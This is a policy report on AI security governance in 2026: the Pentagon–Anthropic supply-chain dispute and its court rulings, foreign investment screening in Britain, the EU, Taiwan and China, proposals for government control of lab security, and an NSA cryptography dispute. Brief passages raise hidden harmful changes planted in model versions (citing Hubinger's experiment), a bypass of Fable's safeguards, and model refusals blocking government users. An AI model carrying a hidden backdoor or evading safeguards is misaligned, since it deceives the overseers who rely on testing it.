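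In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not anticipate. The Pentagon objected that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions.

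On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March relied on sections 3252 and 4713 (Mayer Brown, 2026).

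The Pentagon was concerned about Anthropic's influence over its own model. A developer decides through training what its model will and won't do, and outsiders cannot fully inspect the result. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war if the company thought the military had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

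Part of the argument failed in court, where the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model after delivering it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future version.

Hubinger's experiment suggests that such a change is technically possible and that tests might not find it. But this applies to any company's model, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic.

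### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and set aside the section 3252 designation. She read the statute as aimed at covert attacks and found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would carry one out. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or openly insisting on contract terms.

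Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped the safeguards in section 3252. Hegseth did not discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, not from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

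On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, because it could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access.

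The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this law does not require a bad motive. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

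One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Lin's ruling, the agency was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but said the Pentagon will need new versions and "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also accepted that Hegseth preferred a complete break to studying every contractor's use of Claude. He considered any mistake over advance notice harmless because Anthropic later received the Pentagon's reasons, replied and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

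Katsas also rejected the free-speech claim. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept expanding its relationship with the company. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history, because the restrictions had also existed for years without alarming the Pentagon. The timing doesn't show which conclusion is right, since Amodei's statement on 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. The breadth of the original orders is better evidence of punishment, because making the housing finance regulator stop using Claude does not protect a military operation. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower section 4713 exclusion,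 which fits the contract dispute more closely.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deliberate deception. On her reading, a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product would not count as manipulation. She warned that the next AI supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she found that the law did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide the free-speech claim.

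Her reading seems better. If motive and openness are irrelevant, a software company whose product stops working when the licence expires might be a security risk, since it designed the product to deny the customer its use. Every leading AI developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's test could apply to any of them. But the words "any person" support the majority, and Congress chose them for the 2018 law when it could have copied the narrower wording already in section 3252.

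### Dependable supply or punishment?

Supporters of the designation treat it as a question of dependable supply. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who had supported the government in the appeal, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The concern is legitimate, because a commander who does not know whether a model will refuse an order cannot rely on it when planning, and replacing the model mid-operation could be dangerous.

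Critics think the Pentagon turned a defence against foreign sabotage on a domestic company that had embarrassed it. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger behind section 3252 as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that the majority interpreted the 2018 law by relying on a dictionary, while Congress's own statements point to different threats. An early Lawfare analysis accepted that Claude raised real reliability questions but concluded that the designation exceeded the statute.

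The government's later conduct fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department also told the court the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. If the Pentagon expected Anthropic to plant hidden flaws, code for its most sensitive systems would be one of the first things it protected. The evidence supports a decision to change suppliers much better than a finding that Anthropic might attack the military's systems.

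NSPM-11 deals with dependable supply more directly. Its policy is that no commercial entity may disable or alter an AI system without approval. This applies to every supplier, and the government doesn't have to call any of them an adversary. The evidence in the California case suggests that Anthropic already met most of this requirement, because it could not alter a delivered model and the Pentagon approved each new model.

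The rule would not have ended the dispute, though. Approving a new model does not reveal everything its developer trained into it. A contract that forbids certain uses also doesn't disable anything, so the Pentagon would still need a separate term allowing "all lawful uses". The military can insist on that term and buy from someone else if a developer refuses.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the section 4713 exclusion keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's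 supply chain, even though Lin has set aside the designation under section 3252.

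## How do other countries guard their AI technology?

Like the United States, Britain and the European Union rely mainly on investment screening. Taiwan protects a list of vital technologies under criminal law. China combines investment review with export controls and, reportedly, limits on travel. In April 2026 it used its review powers to order Meta to undo its purchase of an AI company founded in China.

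| System | What it covers | Who decides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Purchases of companies and assets by buyers of any nationality | A minister | Conditions, a ban or a forced sale |
| European Union | Foreign investment in sensitive sectors, including some AI | Each member state | Conditions or a ban under national law |
| Taiwan | Theft of listed core technologies | The courts | Prison, and fines for employers as well as staff |
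| China | Foreign investment and exports of listed technology | Planning and commerce officials | A ban, an order to undo a deal, or refusal of an export licence |

### Britain

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must get approval before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company working in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The buyer needs further approval to cross higher thresholds. Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act Reforms* notes that a deal completed without the required approval is void and can lead to civil and criminal penalties. Ministers can also "call in" other deals for a full review.

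Unlike CFIUS, British ministers can review purchases by domestic buyers. They can also review a licence for know-how without a company being sold. Their first ban under the Act, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. CFIUS would probably have no power over such a licence. But the British rules are weaker on small stakes. If a foreign state's fund bought 4% of a British AI developer and gained the right to observe board meetings, it would not have to notify anyone. Ministers could intervene only if the stake gave the fund material influence over the company's policy.

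The current definition of an AI company, which dates from 2021, covers companies that research AI, or develop products that use it, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A company that builds vehicle-tracking software around someone else's model clearly qualifies, but the developer of a general chatbot could argue that it has none of these purposes.

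In July 2025, UK ministers proposed dropping the three purposes. The government's draft *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, digital content or decisions. It would cover companies that create these systems, change their capabilities, or test them for safety or security.

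Some respondents found this too broad and suggested a threshold based on computing power. In its March 2026 response, the UK government (2026) agreed to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems, but did not announce a threshold. The changes would exclude routine testing and most companies that only use licensed AI. The chatbot developer would clearly need approval for a sale, but the vehicle-tracking company probably would not. These changes still needed legislation in late September 2026, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

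The UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, nearly four times as many as CFIUS assessed in 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that officials reviewed 1,220 of them and cleared 95.6% without further action. Ministers called in the other 54 for closer review, along with six deals that nobody had notified. They made nine final orders, eight of which set conditions. The ninth stopped Versarien, a British graphene company, from transferring assets to a joint venture with a Chinese partner.

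AI was not prominent in these interventions. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) notes that synthetic biology was the only one of the 17 areas without a call-in, so at least one call-in involved AI, but none of the nine final orders appears to have involved AI.

The Act applies equally to every nationality, but Chinese buyers face far more scrutiny. They accounted for 2% of accepted notifications but 30% of call-ins (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *It's that time of the year again*). Taking the 1,220 reviewed notifications as a base, that is about 18 call-ins for roughly 25 notifications, compared with about 31 for nearly 900 among buyers linked to Britain. Rounding makes the Chinese figure imprecise, but not by enough to explain the difference.

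Enforcement has been mild so far. Officials found 42 possible cases of buyers completing deals without the required approval, and fined nobody. Forced sales can also take years. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) describes FTDI, a British chip company in which Chinese state-affiliated investors bought 80.2% in December 2021, just before the Act took effect. Ministers called in the deal for review in November 2023 and ordered a sale a year later. They approved a new buyer only in July 2026, more than four and a half years after the original purchase.

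### The European Union

The European Commission can comment on a foreign purchase of a European AI company, but only national governments can block it. An EU regulation in force since 2020 helps them exchange information about such deals but doesn't require them to screen any. Its replacement will make screening compulsory from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

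The EU's new rules on screening foreign investment require every member country to cover AI. Foreign investors will need permission before investing in a company that researches or develops AI systems meeting certain criteria, according to Noerr's *European Parliament votes on new FDI Screening Regulation*. When negotiators reached a political agreement on the rules, Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* described the focus as general-purpose AI with relevance to space or defence.

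That condition leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Almost any capable general-purpose model could help an army plan its supplies or write software, so a strict government could screen investment in every leading developer. A more lenient government could decide that a model is relevant only if its developer has military customers.

The new regulation also covers foreign investors who buy through a subsidiary in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that the old regulation generally did not cover such investors, in a case about a Hungarian quarry whose buyer had a parent company in Bermuda.

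Compulsory screening will change little by itself, because 26 of the 27 EU countries already had a screening system at the time of the political agreement and Cyprus was about to introduce one. The common minimum may matter more, though Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) notes that countries can still go beyond it. The Netherlands will add AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and three other sectors to its rules in January 2027, a year before the EU deadline. *Netherlands expands investment screening to AI and biotech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this will affect hundreds of companies.

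The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) describes an EU cooperation mechanism through which national governments will share information about high-risk cases. This should help when a developer has its headquarters in one country and its data centre or defence customers in another. But the country reviewing the deal can overrule other countries' objections, and an investor whom France turned away could still look for a similar company in a country that applies only the minimum rules.

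### Taiwan and the TSMC case

In 2022 Taiwan's parliament added economic espionage to the National Security Act. The law protects trade secrets in "national core key technologies". The government's list of these technologies includes methods for making chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, which include the leading AI chips.

Anyone who steals such a secret for a foreign power faces five to 12 years in prison. If the thief only intended the secret to be used abroad, the sentence is three to ten years, and prosecutors don't have to link the theft to a foreign government. American economic espionage law has no such alternative, which is partly why the espionage charges against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding failed.

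Taiwanese prosecutors used the law to protect TSMC's two-nanometre process, the company's most advanced method of making chips. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC to work for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes machines for coating, etching and cleaning silicon wafers. The judge said Chen was believed to have used his relationships with former TSMC colleagues to collect the company's secrets, WOKV reported. He photographed and copied the material.

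Prosecutors charged Chen and others in August 2025 with unlawfully obtaining the secrets. The prosecutors alleged that Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron win more equipment orders from TSMC, according to The Standard.

On 27 April 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Three other TSMC engineers received six, three and two years, according to the Taipei Times (2026), which describes the case as the first under the Act to involve a company. The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak of advanced 2nm chip* (2026) reports that the court also convicted a Tokyo Electron employee and fined the company's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for inadequate supervision. The ruling was open to appeal.

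The company may not have to pay the fine. *TSMC 2nm trade secret leak case fined NT$150 million* (2026), an automated news digest from AI News NQ Analysis, reports that the court suspended the fine for three years and ordered the company to pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Tokyo Electron denied any organisational involvement and said no confidential information had leaked. Taiwanese law makes an employer liable for theft by its staff unless the employer did its best to prevent it, so the fine does not imply that managers ordered the theft.

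Leaks through suppliers are hard to prevent, because a chipmaker has to tell suppliers a lot about its process for their machines to work properly. Staff on both sides therefore have ordinary reasons to talk, and an improper request from a former colleague may not seem unusual. Tokyo Electron also supplies TSMC's rivals Samsung and Intel. If a toolmaker built stolen know-how into its machines, its other customers could benefit without receiving any documents. There is no public evidence that Tokyo Electron did this. Industry veterans told Fortune (2025) that they saw no clear reason for the company to risk its relationship with TSMC.

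AI developers depend on suppliers in a similar way. A chip designer may need to know what the next model will require, and training-data companies such as Mercor also learn about a developer's plans. Developers can limit what each supplier learns and ask their own staff to report requests from former colleagues. Chen's sentence might deter others, but the law was already in force and did not deter him or his colleagues.

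### China's controls

In August 2020 the Chinese government added several AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. They included algorithms that recommend content based on users' data. Trump was then trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business, and the change gave Beijing a say over the app's most valuable component. In 2025 the United States withdrew a rule that would have required a comparable licence for model weights.

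Beijing also limits foreign investment in AI companies. Chinese agencies told leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI and StepFun, to refuse American investment unless they got clearance, according to a Bloomberg report that Quartz (2026) summarises. The US Treasury is trying to stop many of the same deals because they could strengthen Chinese companies, while Beijing seems to fear that American investors will take technology or control out of the country.

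The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people face such limits. RAND also recommends travel rules for companies that want to protect their know-how from capable states, but the employer would set them rather than the government. Travel limits also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues they might learn from.

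### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus offers an AI agent that can code an app, research a market or prepare a budget. It relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, when its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025. Its value therefore lay mainly in its software, customers and staff rather than in model weights.

Manus moved to Singapore in July 2025. By the end of the year it reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue, growing by 20% a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. In December Meta announced it would buy the company and began adding its technology to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The price was reportedly around $2 billion, according to CnTechPost's *China blocks Facebook parent Meta's takeover of AI startup Manus* (2026).

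In January 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning agency, opened a security review of Meta's $2 billion acquisition of Manus. The Keyword reported that officials also examined whether the sale complied with export controls and technology transfer rules. In March, they barred Manus's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China, according to Rallies' *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Manus Acquisition Citing Security Concerns*, a short summary for investors that does not name its source for this.

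On 27 April, the commission announced in one line that it was prohibiting the foreign acquisition of Manus and had required the parties to withdraw. The announcement did not name Meta, according to WTOP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The Beijing lawyer Zhou writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

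The American process is much like this one. Trump also ordered foreign owners to sell Jupiter Systems and EMCORE's chip business after those deals had closed, and the government published little of its evidence in either case. But CFIUS reports to Congress every year, and American courts can check whether the parties had a fair chance to respond. China's foreign investment law makes security review decisions final.

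Chinese officials also blocked the sale of Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore. Quartz concluded that moving abroad does not protect a company whose technology and talent came from China. By contrast, if an American start-up moved all its operations to Toronto and a Chinese company bought it there, CFIUS could review little beyond whatever the start-up still had in the United States.

The US Treasury's October 2026 investment proposal follows similar reasoning and would also cover Chinese-run companies that have moved abroad. China could therefore stop a start-up like Manus from selling to Americans, while the US stops Americans from investing in it.

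Undoing the purchase is harder than forbidding it. Quartz reported that by April, money had changed hands and Manus's employees had joined Meta. The parties can return shares and cash, but Meta's engineers had about four months to learn how the product worked. It is unclear whether the companies have finished separating.

Beijing had ways to make Meta cooperate. It had reportedly barred two of Manus's most important people from leaving China. Meta also earned about $18 billion from customers in China in 2024, mostly from businesses advertising to people abroad.

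The decision may have kept some know-how in Chinese hands, but it also gives founders who hope to sell to a foreign company a reason to move abroad before starting the business.

### Cooperation and conflict among allies

Agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand publish joint security advice for AI. In their April 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems, for example, they recommend keeping model weights in isolated, tightly restricted storage. Joint advice saves companies that work in several countries from reconciling five sets of recommendations, but following it is voluntary.

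Allies also share information about investors. A 2018 law lets CFIUS exchange information with allied governments for national security purposes. Investors from four allies are exempt from some CFIUS reviews, but only if those allies run effective screening systems of their own. If Britain blocks a fund, a warning can help Canada when the same fund tries to invest there. But Canada may decide differently, and an agency may withhold its best evidence to protect a source.

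One country's rules can hurt companies in allied countries. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2019. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List, which included Wingtech. American officials had already told the Dutch government that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption, according to Dutch court documents.

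The Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions the day after the American rule came out, saying it feared the company's technology and production would move to China. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025. The dispute helps explain why the Netherlands is widening its screening rules, which are meant to stop risky purchases before they happen.

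Companies in allied countries also compete for the same people. In November 2025, TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel, and said it was highly likely that he had passed on secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025). Intel rejected the accusation. The US government had bought about a tenth of Intel a few months earlier, so strictly enforcing Taiwan's secrecy laws could hurt a company partly owned by Taiwan's most important ally.

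Britain may soon frustrate the United States too. In October 2026, ministers proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with broad discretion to inspect them and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Britain has a reasonable interest in checking models that its hospitals and banks use, and inspectors can test a model without holding its weights. But if a dozen governments claimed the same power, an American developer would have to give many more outsiders access to sensitive systems and might have no say in how those governments vetted them.

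## Should governments take charge of AI companies' security?

The US government offers AI companies help against foreign spies, but each company still decides how well to guard its models. Some former officials and researchers think this leaves a national security problem to businesses that cannot yet keep out a capable state. The case for making companies meet tested standards for their newest models is strong. The case for having the government run their security is weaker, because agencies have lost important secrets of their own and already influence AI companies largely out of public view.

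### Four positions

The Trump administration favours voluntary partnership. NSPM-11 offers willing companies threat intelligence and help with vetting, but leaves them mainly responsible for their own security. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also holds companies mainly responsible, as Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI threat fusion centre, an office where several agencies pool what they know. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, also favours government help. Partnership can begin without a new law, but the company with the worst security can decline to take part.

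Others want binding standards with outside tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level would require its own safeguards. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff work inside weapons factories, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

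The quality of such a system depends on its examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a different proposal, which would require CAISI to test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were late, so a short-staffed agency would hardly constrain developers. The institute noted that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The same is probably true of security inspectors.

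A third group compares AI companies with defence contractors. A contractor that handles classified information must appoint a security officer, run a programme against insider threats, report suspicious contacts and limit foreign owners' influence. Anthropic is cleared for classified work, but the accompanying rules protect the government's secrets, not the company's commercial weights. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The president would still need Congress to bind developers that sell nothing to the government.

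Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the government to go further once AI is far more capable than people. In an interview quoted in *Control Plane*, he predicted a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government, and said that at the very least "intelligence agencies need to run security for these labs". In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he imagined the core researchers moving to a secure site.

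| Position | Who sets the level of security | Who checks it | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership | The company | The company, with agencies' help | Mostly the company |
| Binding standards | Government | Outside examiners | The company |
| Defence-contractor rules | Government, mainly through contracts | Government inspectors | Partly taxpayers, through contract prices |
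| Government-run facilities | Government | Government | Mostly taxpayers |

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", according to Constantin. OpenAI also accepts, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules for powerful AI. But Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told Marketplace that some frontier companies might not want the oversight that traditional defence companies face. Her doubt is reasonable, because a company can welcome federal rules in general and still fight the ones that put examiners in its offices or limit whom it may hire.

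### Who pays for a theft

The economic argument for intervention is that a developer pays for its own security, while other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues more broadly that companies' commercial incentives will affect national security, including how well the country limits misuse of AI.

An AI developer will tend to spend too little on security whenever outsiders would bear a large share of the damage from a theft. Suppose a better security system would cost a developer $500 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a successful theft from 10% to 4%. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business, the system would save it an average of $120 million a year, so the developer would not buy it. But if the theft would also do $18 billion of damage to other people, for example through cyberattacks, the total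 saving would average $1.2 billion a year, more than twice what the system costs. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

Competition makes this worse, because a company that invests in security when its rivals don't could fall behind. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a very large investment. A common rule would at least put American companies under the same burden.

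Developers already have strong reasons to protect weights that cost them so much to produce, which helps explain the defences they have built. But *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. Hacktron reached internal code and submitted a harmless change as proof. A foreign intelligence service would have more people, more time and no reason to reveal that it had broken in.

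The other argument for intervention is that only a state has the relevant intelligence, such as an intercepted message that names an engineer at an AI company. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly urged federal agencies in a submission to the government to use their unique capabilities and legal powers against theft and tampering (IAPS, 2025).

This second argument requires only that an agency warn the company, which it can do without taking control of the company's security. In the case of Jensen Huang and the suspected spy, it is unclear whether anyone warned Nvidia in time. In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence* (2026), Deeks and Eichensehr want Congress to investigate whether other important companies are equally unaware of spies, and to push companies and the executive branch to improve their defences.

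### The government's own record

The US government has also failed to keep some of its most valuable secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and others gave the Soviet Union designs from the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, and the first Soviet test in 1949 used a close copy of an American bomb. In 2015 officials disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. A vetting scheme for AI researchers would create more such records. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and North Korea used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to a November 2026 headline in Nextgov.

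These failures do not show that the companies would do better. Intelligence agencies face constant attack from the most capable states, and the public hears much more about the secrets they lose than the ones they keep. An agency would probably guard a file better than a developer at SL3. But if the government gathered several developers' weights or personnel records in one place, a single breach could expose them all.

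Officials can also overreact. In June 2026, government action took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, two of the most capable American models, offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, argued that the technique only made Fable do things that many publicly available models could also do (Tech Policy Press, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). If he is right, customers lost access for little gain in security.

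Governments can also be too lenient. Deeks and Eichensehr write that Huang resigned over the spying allegations, but Nvidia's board reinstated him at President Trump's behest. The president may have had good commercial or diplomatic reasons, but the episode suggests that a government in charge of a company's security might not always put security first.

Contractor-style rules would also cause the companies to lose staff, because normally only US citizens can get a security clearance and many of the best AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that companies can keep recruiting them if vetting depends on the risk each person poses. A developer might, for example, check an engineer with access to unreleased weights much more thoroughly than one who designs the chatbot's menus. Companies would lose fewer researchers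 this way than under a citizenship rule, but good applicants might still take other jobs rather than wait months for a check.

### Secrecy and state power

Outsiders already know little about how the US government supervises frontier models. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities and another for choosing "trusted partners" to receive models early. Because both processes take place inside government agencies, one project in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes adding independent assessment and published criteria. Lawmakers had criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach by August, when *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on secret safety measures.

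The administration still had not published its framework for these models by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime".

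Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If the government holds back a model for a bad reason, customers and independent researchers cannot point out the error, and competitors cannot tell whether officials are treating them fairly. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) adds that "cybersecurity" can substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices.

The larger worry is that control over security could become control over AI. People use the same models to write software, teach children and plan military operations, so an agency that decides who may work on a model or see it has influence over much more than spying. In *Locked Down*, Leicht thinks governments will inevitably treat frontier AI as a matter of national security. He fears that blind trust in this process would leave control of the technology to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

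Supporters of intervention can answer that a private company's control over such a technology is also a concentration of power, and that voters can at least replace a government. Richards and Arrington (2026) argue for independent oversight of frontier AI in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*. Clear, well-designed rules would also reduce the danger of arbitrary state power, which is a reason to prefer them to informal cooperation. A company can challenge a published standard in court, but it may not dare to refuse a private request from a government that has already excluded Anthropic from military supply chains after a disagreement.

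### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that Google had made some progress too.

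On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause this cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request but was unsure whether every company had agreed. He wrote that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

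Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They did not mention a pause. Three days later, in the statement that Lotz published, the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology". The agency said its collaboration would let companies develop their technology securely and "at full speed".

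These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because an agency could ask two companies to pause one narrow line of work and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. The companies' restrictions on access would also be consistent with a request to confine the work to a small team, but none of this shows that the research stopped.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports closer coordination between the companies, the agencies and other cryptographers. But in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (2026) distinguishes being careful about disclosure from slowing discovery. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser has a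 commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

Secrecy has delayed the spread of some discoveries in cryptography but has not prevented it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented an encryption method that the agency kept secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented essentially the same method about four years later, in 1977. IBM researchers found a powerful way to attack codes in 1974 and kept it secret after talks with the NSA. Academics did not publish the technique until 1990, about 16 years later. With AI the delay could be much shorter, since two companies have just made similar discoveries independently.

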